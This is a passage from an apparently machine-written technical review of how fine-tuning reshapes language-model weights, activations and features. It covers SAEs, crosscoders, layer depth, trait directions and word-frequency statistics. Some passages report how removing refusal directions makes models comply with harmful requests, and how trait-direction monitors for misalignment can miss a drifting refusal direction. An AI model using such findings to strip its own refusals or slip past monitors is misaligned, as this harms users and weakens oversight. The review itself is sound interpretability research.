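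The result changed when the prompts were identical and only the answer words differed, for example "Yes" and "No" in one version and "True" and "False" in another. Activations before the answer were then the same in every version, so a score based on them picked the best source only 20 per cent of the time, which is chance level. Fisher similarity picked it 66.7 per cent of the time, and the errors alone did so 72.2 per cent of the time. These percentages come from nine small runs with six sets of answer words each, so the difference between the last two may be due to chance.

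Squaring the products is a problem for safety uses because it could make a dataset that trains a model to refuse certain requests look nearly identical to one that trains it to comply with them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. If "yes" is correct, the errors are −0.3 and 0.3. If "no" is correct, they are 0.7 and −0.7. These errors push the model in opposite directions, but squaring removes the sign, so the two tasks have a similarity of 1.

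## Comparisons of activations: which features and layers shift

To study activations, researchers run the same inputs through a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the resulting vectors. This gives more direct evidence of how fine-tuning affects the model's handling of a text. Weight comparisons and Fisher scores can show only where the model changed or is likely to change.

### Ways to compare two sets of activations

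Cosine similarity compares the directions of an input's activation vectors before and after training. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the activations for different inputs relate to each other in each model. Linear CKA subtracts each model's average activation, takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and computes the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products. If training only rotates all the activations together, CKA is 1. Procrustes distance also ignores rotation, because it rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance that remains.

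All three measures can miss an important change. Suppose a layer's activation is (100, 1) on harmful requests and (100, −1) on harmless ones, and fine-tuning swaps the two. The cosine similarity between each request's old and new activations is 0.9998, because the large first coordinate is the same. CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, because the two groups are as far apart as before. But a later layer that uses the second coordinate now receives the "harmful" signal on harmless requests.

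A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. A probe trained on the old model would reveal the swap by misclassifying every request in the new model, but one trained on the new model would miss the swap because it would classify every request correctly. Probes also test only the properties that researchers thought to label, and they can pick up information that the model never uses.

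A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network, trained without labels, that breaks an activation into many features. Its encoder gives each feature a strength and sets most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. The analysis misses any part of the activation that the features can't rebuild.

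In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) shows how widely two of these measures can differ. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small assistant model, separately on four datasets and compared its activations before and after, using SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. The table gives average cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26.

| Fine-tuning data | Raw activations | SAE features |
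|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples; the others had 2,000) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

As with blocks of weights, the changes are sizeable despite these high raw similarities. At a similarity of 0.96, the change is about 28 per cent of a vector's length. The SAE figures may exaggerate the change because the encoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in the activation can switch a feature off completely.

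### What post-training leaves in place

Du and colleagues used both comparisons and interventions to study four aspects of post-training: factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a fully post-trained version.

Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" to find where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one activation with its counterpart from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of how much each location affects the answer. In the Llama models, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.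 Before comparing the maps, they set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which probably raises the correlation because most locations are then zero in both maps. The result supports the claim that the main storage locations stay the same, but it provides little evidence about locations with weaker effects.

They also moved activations between models. Those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones.

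Post-training hardly changed the representation of truth. Du and colleagues defined a "truthfulness direction" as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the post-trained Llama model about as well as that model's own probe, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points on six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also flipped its answers about as effectively as adding its own direction.

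By contrast, the refusal direction in the base model was very different from those in the SFT and fully post-trained versions. The table shows how often the fully post-trained Llama model refused when Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction from its activations on harmful requests, or added one on harmless requests.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed (%) | Harmless requests, direction added (%) |
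|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |
| SFT version | 36 | 98 |
| Fully post-trained model | 1 | 100 |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on the finished assistant. But the base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests. Adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59 per cent of harmless ones, and adding the same direction to the SFT version produced refusals 85 per cent of the time. So refusal existed before post-training, but its connection to the base model's representation seems to weaken over successive stages of training.

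Post-trained assistants also tend to be more overconfident than their base models. Du and colleagues tested one possible cause, a set of "entropy neurons" in the last MLP block that make the model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Mostly the same neurons played this role before and after post-training, with similar properties, so they do not explain the difference in confidence, and its cause is still unknown.

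### Old features on new inputs

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the refusal direction changes in post-training because features the base model already had come to respond to different inputs, rather than because post-training builds a new feature.

One study trained SAEs on the activations of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the matching chat models. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. If chat training created many new features, an SAE trained only on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 more.

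One explanation is that the two models' activations are very similar. To test it, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on depth. On these tokens, the SAE's error in rebuilding the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the chat and base activations, so the base model's features approximated the chat activation better than the base activation did. Of the features active in either model on the same token, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared between about 18 and 67.

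This supports the drift hypothesis but doesn't rule out new features. An SAE with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many new directions by combining old ones. Unexplained variance also depends mostly on the largest components of an activation, so a new feature that is small but important for behaviour would barely affect it.

The case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. For both the base and chat models, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless requests. They then combined the top 64 features from each ranking to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Only five features were in both sets. The combination chosen from the chat model's activity had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the one chosen from the base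 model's activity.

Removing the first combination from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the second lowered it only to about 70 per cent. Adding the first combination made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the second made it refuse less than 5 per cent. Features that existed before chat training can therefore control much of the chat model's refusal. But a similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and new features could account for some of it.

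Feature drift also explains how Du and colleagues could find a different refusal direction without any new features. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, one for violent topics and one for apologies. In the base model, harmful requests activate only the first, so the average difference between harmful and harmless requests points along it. If chat training makes harmful requests activate only the second, the difference turns by 90 degrees, even though both features already existed in the base model.

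### The search for new features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on both the base and chat models at once, so it can represent features that only the chat model has, unlike an SAE trained on the base model alone. For a given input, each feature has one strength but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero length, the feature appears to belong only to the chat model.

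*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test often fails. Earlier crosscoders kept their features sparse by penalizing each one in proportion to its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on some input, and contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder learns a length L that minimises the squared error plus a penalty. With a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length, this sum for the base model is (0.3 − L)² + 0.6L, which is smallest at L = 0. The chat model's length is 0.7. The feature therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model uses it at 30 per cent of the strength.

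The other problem is that the crosscoder can split one shared feature in two. A single feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 units to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add 1 unit each, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

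False positives can be detected by multiplying each chat-only direction by the factor that best explains the base model's activations, doing the same for the chat model, and dividing the first factor by the second. In the example of shrinkage, the factors are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3, the true value. Separate versions of this ratio distinguish shrinkage from splitting. In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the old penalty labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed these tests.

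The remedy is to replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features per batch of text. A split feature then uses up two places instead of one, so training discourages splitting. This version labelled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them passed the tests. They include features for false information, personal questions to the assistant, and several triggers of refusal.

Both research groups studied Gemma 2 2B, and their findings conflict less than their conclusions do. If chat training makes two old features regularly occur together, a crosscoder may represent the combination as one new feature, while an SAE from the base model represents it as two old ones. Whether a feature counts as new therefore depends partly on the dictionary used. This matters for forecasting because a developer can list the base model's features before fine-tuning and try to predict which will change,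 but cannot list features that do not exist yet.

### Depth

Studies of SFT consistently find that activations change most near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network, but by as much as 12 units in the last five layers. Activations are much larger near the output in both versions, which inflates the distances there, but CKA doesn't depend on scale.

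Fine-tuning may change activations more in late layers because of what those layers represent, or because their weights change more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) separates these explanations with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. Billa measured the change in activations at seven depths and fitted a line, whose slope is positive when activations change more near the output. Under ordinary training, with several variations, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs.

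Billa then equalised the weight changes by rescaling each layer's update after every training step to 0.1 per cent of the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. For a layer whose weights have a total length of 50, updates of length 0.2 and 0.01 would both become 0.05. The table shows the slopes for small models trained to predict the next token. In sequential models, the MLP block takes the attention block's output as input. In parallel models, both blocks take the same input and the model adds their outputs.

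| Model | Block type | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The slope remained in the sequential models, disappeared in one parallel model and shrank in the other. It often disappeared under contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same text. Billa suggests that the early layers had almost no gradient in those runs, so equalising the updates mainly amplified noise. The difference between block types did not hold in larger models. With equalised updates, next-token training gave a slope of 0.10 in OPT-1.3B, about half the usual value for that family, and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B, steeper than under ordinary training.

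In next-token training of models with more than a billion weights, larger weight updates in late layers don't explain the whole pattern, though the evidence is a single run on each of two models. Any slope they don't explain may still not mean that late layers are special. Late activations also reflect weight changes in earlier layers, so equal weight changes in every layer could accumulate into larger activation changes near the output. All the runs used Wikipedia text, and none involved instruction data, preference training or reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to safety tuning.

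Billa also tried to predict before training how steep the slope would be, using a score that compares the loss gradients at the last layer's activations under the pretraining and new objectives. In eight of nine models, new objectives whose gradients differed more from the pretraining gradients tended to produce steeper slopes. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since the ranking for each model covered only four or five objectives.

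The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5 per cent on school mathematics when Zhao, Gong and colleagues added LoRA matrices to only an intermediate fifth of its layers, against 28 per cent with LoRA in all layers and roughly the same number of trainable weights. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model's layers gave 13.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for training all of them. *Where to Adapt Matters*, by contrast, reports good results from training sensitive layers, which tended to be early or late. The best layers may depend on the model and the task.

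Safety tuning followed the usual depth pattern when measured by the similarity of all SAE features, which was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22. Chopra nevertheless claims that it is an exception because it disrupts more features in early layers, citing 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The other three tasks had no more at layer 7 than at layer 22. But Chopra looked up the ten most affected features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so the counts only reflect the number of such directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

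### Forecasting feature shifts from examples in the prompt

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a forecasting method that needs an SAE but no training. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They assume that putting training examples in the prompt shifts roughly the same features as fine-tuning on them.

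The first step in calculating the SAE-based transferability score is to run the model on questions from the fine-tuning set, with and without two worked examples in front, and select the 100 SAE features whose strength changes most. The second step is to measure how strongly another subject involves those features. One version of the score adds up the features' average strengths on questions from that subject. The other adds up the squared changes in those features when five worked examples from that subject are added to the prompt.

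For example, suppose that mathematics examples change an "equation" feature by 0.9 and a "contract" feature by 0.1, and that the method keeps only the top feature. If the equation feature has an average strength of 0.5 on physics questions and 0.05 on law questions, physics gets ten times the score of law. The method therefore predicts that fine-tuning on mathematics will change accuracy more in physics than in law, but it does not predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

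The first step worked well for SFT. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. Choosing 100 of the SAE's 28,672 features at random would match fewer than one on average. For datasets on code and health, the overlaps were 62 and 57. Applying the same method to raw activation coordinates gave much less overlap, because fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly over them.

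The table shows the correlation between the score and the size of the accuracy change across subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Model | Score from feature strength | Score from examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For the Qwen model, simpler forecasts did far worse. The correlation with the accuracy changes was 0.03 for raw activation strength and 0.11 for the similarity between each subject's activations and those on the training data. Even comparing activations before and after the actual fine-tuning gave a correlation of only 0.61.

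The correlations are probably too high, though, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed them only on the subjects with the largest and smallest accuracy changes. With just eight subjects, a correlation of 0.78 also has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 0.17 to 0.96. The reported margins of 0.01 to 0.03 reflect variation between repeated runs, not the choice of subjects.

Accuracy fell in nearly every subject, by as much as 12 percentage points in engineering, so in practice the score predicted how far it would fall. To use the score to decide what to protect, the researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to the training data, split in proportion to the two subjects' scores, and performance in the two subjects was balanced. The model kept most of its improvement in mathematics, rising from 74.7 to 80.1 per cent, compared with 81.3 without the added examples.

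The forecast failed for reinforcement learning. Far fewer of the predicted features matched those that changed, and the score correlated only weakly with the accuracy changes. The correlation was strong again when the researchers replaced the predicted features with the ones that actually changed, so the second step still works and the difficulty is predicting which features will change. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning has no given answers to put in the prompt. It may also reshape activations differently. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that SFT and preference training spread the final layer's activations over more directions, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards concentrated them in fewer.

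In-context learning may be a poor stand-in for SFT on some behaviour too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one trait at a time in a model, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured the side effects on 23 others. The side effects of putting eight examples in the prompt had a rank correlation with those of SFT of 0.67 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but only 0.16 in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. A system prompt asking for the behaviour predicted the side effects of SFT better (0.58), and running the same SFT on other models predicted them better still (0.71). Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their assumption may hold for knowledge and skills but not for traits.

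### Projecting training data onto trait directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers working with Anthropic, forecasts changes in traits such as flattery directly from activations. It uses a direction in activation space for each trait, calculated as the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it does not, much like the refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues cite the work as evidence for feature drift, since the directions exist before the fine-tuning that changes the trait.

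To make a forecast, a developer runs the training responses through the model before fine-tuning and measures how far their average activation lies along the trait direction. The developer then does the same for the model's own responses to the same prompts and subtracts the second figure from the first, because some prompts bring out a trait whatever the training responses contain. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the training responses have an average activation of (2, 1), and the model's own responses average (1, 1), then the projections are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The difference is 0.6, so the training responses show more of the trait than the model's own, and fine-tuning should strengthen it.

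Unlike the transferability score, this forecast indicates whether a named trait will increase or decrease. But it covers only traits that have a prepared direction, and training can change traits that don't appear in the data. Hunter and colleagues found that training on one trait often shifted others, and that models also drifted in characteristic ways regardless of the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, drifted towards its base model. A developer who checked the data only for the trait of interest might miss both effects.

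The same directions can also be used to track a model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to detect when training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally. The method takes the trait directions from the model before fine-tuning, at a layer where adding them strongly changes what the model writes. At each checkpoint, it averages the last-token activations across 115 neutral prompts and projects the average onto each direction.

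This assumes that a direction keeps its meaning while the model changes. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this is a safe assumption for truthfulness but a doubtful one for refusal, at least over all of post-training. Activation along the old refusal direction could stay steady while the model starts using a different one, so anyone monitoring refusal would need to extract the direction again at later checkpoints and compare it with the original.

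## Word statistics: token frequency and contextual diversity

All the forecasts described so far require running the model, whereas a developer could compute word counts from the text alone, in seconds, for any dataset. Word counts would therefore be useful even if they predicted change only moderately well.

### How a token's count affects its gradient

A token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text. Embeddings of prompt tokens get gradients too, even if the loss covers only the response, because the model's predictions of the response depend on the prompt.

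Output weights are different because fine-tuning changes them even for tokens that never occur in its data. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation h and a vector for that token, called its output row. Softmax makes every probability depend on every logit, so every row gets a gradient at each position where the loss applies. As in Sweeney's comparison of tasks, that gradient is h times the token's error, which is p − 1 for the correct next token and p for any other, where p is the token's predicted probability. Suppose h is (2, 1), the model gives "tea" 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "rock" 0.1, and the text continues with "tea". One plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the logit of "tea" by 0.25 and lowers those of "coffee" and "rock" by 0.20 and 0.05.

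The gradients on a token's output row cancel on average when the token follows each context as often as the model predicts. Suppose the model gives "tea", "coffee" and "rock" probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent in some context. If that context occurs many times in the data and the three words follow it at those rates, the average gradient for all three rows is zero. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) derives the general rule for an idealised model that has fixed features and trains only its output rows. In this model, the first update is proportional to the difference between the old and new probabilities of each token in each context. A word can therefore occur thousands of times in the fine-tuning data even though the average gradient on its output row is zero.

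The input embeddings of frequent tokens receive more gradients, but Adam weakens the link between a token's frequency and how far its embedding moves. When a token appears once after a long absence, Adam with its common settings moves the embedding by about 32 times the learning rate, spread over the following steps, because the running average of its squared gradients has shrunk almost to zero. If a token appears in every batch with a steady gradient, its embedding moves by one learning rate per step. The embedding of a token present in one batch out of a thousand would therefore move about 3 per cent as far as that of a token present in all of them, rather than the 0.1 per cent expected if distance were proportional to frequency.

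Some training set-ups don't follow the basic pattern. Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix for input embeddings and output rows, so even tokens absent from the fine-tuning data get gradients. AdamW's weight decay shrinks weights even when they have no gradient, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which this shrinkage affected rare tokens most. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings frozen.

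Embeddings may also change little in practice. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tracked embedding drift in several model families and found that the curve for OLMo2-Instruct stayed flat. The paper interprets this as evidence that post-training has no significant effect on word meanings. Most of the change in a word's representation probably comes from the attention and MLP weights. All tokens share those weights, so fine-tuning can change how a model represents words that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

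### Frequency in pretraining and in fine-tuning

A word's frequency in pretraining and its frequency in the fine-tuning data could have opposite effects on how much fine-tuning changes its representation. Pretraining frequency indicates how stable the representation already is, while frequency in the fine-tuning data indicates how often fine-tuning will update it.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn frequent tokens early in pretraining and rare ones much later. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. The models' predictions for frequent tokens became similar and stayed that way, while their predictions for infrequent tokens ended up further apart than they began. The representations of rare tokens therefore depend more on the particular training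 run, and further training has more room to change them.

Frequent tokens tend to produce smaller errors. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens, had an average confidence of 0.68 on tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times in a fine-tuning dataset and 0.88 on tokens that occurred more than 100,000 times.

A raw count mixes the two effects, because words that are common in pretraining are usually common in fine-tuning data too. Comparing a word's frequency in the two datasets separates the effects better. Suppose the counts per million words are as follows.

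| Word | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 45,000 | 0.9 |
| sorry | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| tort | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The fine-tuning count ranks "the" first, although the model has little to learn about it. The ratio of fine-tuning count to pretraining count is the same for "sorry" and "tort". The model's representation of "tort" is less settled but gets a fiftieth as many fine-tuning updates, so neither the count nor the ratio is enough to predict which representation will change more. Most developers also keep their pretraining data private, so a customer may have to estimate the pretraining counts from text that the model generates.

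### Contextual diversity

The term "contextual diversity" comes from research on reading. Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006), in *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, measured it as the number of passages in a collection that contain a word. A word that occurs 25 times in one passage and nowhere else has a frequency of 25 but a contextual diversity of 1.

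"Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times" (Adelman, Brown and Quesada, 2006) used frequency and diversity to predict how quickly people read words aloud or decide whether a string of letters is a word. Six sets of response times and three text collections gave 18 analyses. After accounting for frequency, diversity improved the prediction in all 18, and people responded faster to words with higher diversity. After accounting for diversity, frequency improved the prediction in only six, and in those, people responded *more slowly* to more frequent words. Frequency had seemed to matter largely because frequent words also tend to have higher diversity.

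Adelman and colleagues point out that their result is hard to reconcile with models in which every exposure to a word strengthens its connections. Gradient descent also learns from every occurrence, but the size of the update varies. Once a language model can predict a word in a given context, repeating the word in that context produces small errors and small gradients. A hundred occurrences in different contexts may therefore change the model more than a hundred in the same context.

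*Facts in Stats* (2025) tested how diversity affects learning by varying the number of sentence templates in which each fact appeared during pretraining. Models took longer to learn the facts when there were more templates. But with very few templates, they usually failed to recall the facts in unfamiliar ones no matter how long they trained, unless the fact always appeared at the same position in the sentence. These results are about accuracy, so they don't show how far the representations moved.

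### The analogy with language history

The best-known link between these statistics and changes in representations comes from historical linguistics. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained word vectors on each decade of six text collections in English, French, German and Chinese, some reaching back to 1800. Each word had one vector per decade, and they measured its rate of change as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between its vectors in consecutive decades.

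"Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change" proposes two laws. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change meaning more slowly. Under the law of innovation, words with many meanings change faster than other words of the same frequency. Across the text collections, the regression coefficient on log frequency ranged from −1.24 to −0.30, and the coefficient on the measure of multiple meanings ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

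Hamilton and colleagues used a different kind of contextual diversity as an indirect measure of how many meanings a word has. They listed the words that occur near a given word more often than chance would predict, then checked how many of those neighbours also occur near one another. "Postage" scores low because its neighbours, such as "mail" and "letter", go together. "Yet" and "even" score high because their neighbours are unrelated. The score had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.8 with frequency, so diverse words would appear to change slowly in a simple comparison, but they changed faster once the regression controlled for frequency.

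This setup resembles fine-tuning because training on each decade started from the previous decade's vectors. Hamilton and colleagues note that frequent words receive more updates, which could make them appear to change more. Frequency has the same effect in fine-tuning, but in their data the effect was too weak to outweigh the tendency of frequent words to change less. The analogy is limited because a word's frequency changes little from one decade to the next, whereas fine-tuning data can suddenly make a rare word common.

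In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) argue that much of the pattern is a measurement artefact. They shuffled a century of English fiction so that every "decade" contained text from all decades, which removed any real change in meaning. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.747 in the shuffled text and −0.748 in the original. Frequency and number of meanings together explained 68 per cent of the variance in the original and 60 per cent in the shuffled text, which leaves 8 points for real change.

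The artefact arises because a vector estimated from few occurrences is noisy. Suppose a word's true vector has length 1 and never changes, and each estimate adds random noise with a squared length of 10 divided by the number of occurrences. With 10 occurrences, two separate estimates have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With 1,000 occurrences, it is about 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99. Measured by cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), the rare word appears to have changed about fifty times as much as the frequent one.

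*Word Embeddings* (2020) found partial support for the law of conformity, which says that frequent words change meaning more slowly, after averaging 32 sets of vectors to reduce noise. Frequency then explained 27 to 37 percentage points more of the variance in real text than in shuffled text, depending on the type of vector. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) had called the debate open, but noted that the law also holds between genres and between political sources. Those differences are closer than historical change is to the shift from pretraining text to fine-tuning text. Frequent words probably change more slowly, though the effect is smaller than the original study suggested. The law of innovation, which says that words with more meanings change faster, is weaker, since Dubossarsky and colleagues found that adding the number of meanings hardly improved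 the prediction.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning avoids most of this artefact if researchers use the same sentences both times, because the activations are then exact. The artefact returns if they average a word's activations over different sentences for each model. Cosine similarity has another bias that averaging does not remove. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Zhou and colleagues (2021), who found that rare words in BERT occupy less varied regions of the embedding space than common ones, which distorts similarity measures. A cosine of 0.95 may therefore indicate a different amount of change for a rare word than for a common one.

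### Which tokens shift in reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning at every position in the trained model's responses. It measures the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 50–50 to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the study's threshold for a large change.

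For Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, the divergence was near zero at over 83 per cent of positions after training with DAPO, and at over 98 per cent after training with SimpleRL, a more conservative method. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The tokens that the model most often wrote at large-change positions included common function words and words related to reasoning, while numerals and mathematical operators dominated the positions with little change. Words like "the" are on the first list because they are common, not because reinforcement learning targets them. The probabilities hardly changed at the great majority of positions where "the" occurred. If "the" occurs 20,000 times and 2 per cent of those positions change a lot, it appears 400 times among the large changes, while a word that occurs 500 times and changes a lot at half of those positions appears 250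 times.

The base model's uncertainty predicted change better than the word itself did. At most positions that changed little, the base model was already confident. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, though DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. Large changes were also more common at the start of a response.

One experiment suggests that token frequency alone can't predict even the direction of change. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model that translated French into English. A second model translated the English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The first model began to use the most frequent English words less. When a reference translation contained "to", the model produced it only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers added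 a reward for fluent English, the model overused frequent tokens instead. These networks were tiny by current standards, and most present-day methods limit such drift, but the direction of change can depend on the reward in any fine-tuning that uses one.

### Surprise in context

Unlike a word's count, the probability that a model gives the word depends on the context. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested whether this probability predicts unwanted side effects of training. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". The texts ranged from plain facts to nonsense, such as the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers did a separate training run for each text, inserting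 it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data.

After training on the vermilion text, a model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" for the colour of sand rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio for that prompt is 100.

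Of eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length and overall loss, the keyword's probability in its original context was the most reliable predictor of priming. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused little when it was higher. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after a model had been trained on a text as few as three times.

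Sun and colleagues did not measure word frequency, but their result bears directly on it. Each keyword occurs in 110 texts, and the relationship holds among the texts for a single keyword. A word's overall frequency is the same in all of them, so context, not frequency, must explain why some texts cause far more priming than others.

An intervention supports the view that surprising keywords cause priming. Researchers took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate phrases that made the keyword less surprising. Median priming fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The added phrases also changed other properties of the texts, but two other ways of expanding the texts reduced priming less.

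The mechanism is still unknown. The first gradient can't explain it, because the error for the correct token, 1 − p, is 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 and almost 1 at 0.00001. The total change needed differs much more. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 increases its natural logarithm by 11.5, compared with 2.3 from 0.1. If this larger change caused the priming, the two should grow together during training. They did in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

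Priming depended heavily on the largest weight updates. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of updates cut median priming by 96 per cent in PaLM 2 and left learning of the text largely intact. The relationship between probability and priming was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data. This is another reason to doubt that examples in a prompt can always replace fine-tuning.

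### Variation that frequency does not explain

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed most of the influence of pretraining frequency by replacing the names of 1,000 real concepts, such as dogs and love, with fictional ones. They trained models on facts about the renamed concepts, then on unrelated biographies, and measured how much the models forgot about each concept.

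Concepts differed widely in how well the models learned and retained them, even though every name was new. Some of this variation may reflect the number of training examples per concept. The other concepts in the training data also mattered. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside 100 closely related ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.575, compared with 0.759 alongside 100 unrelated ones.

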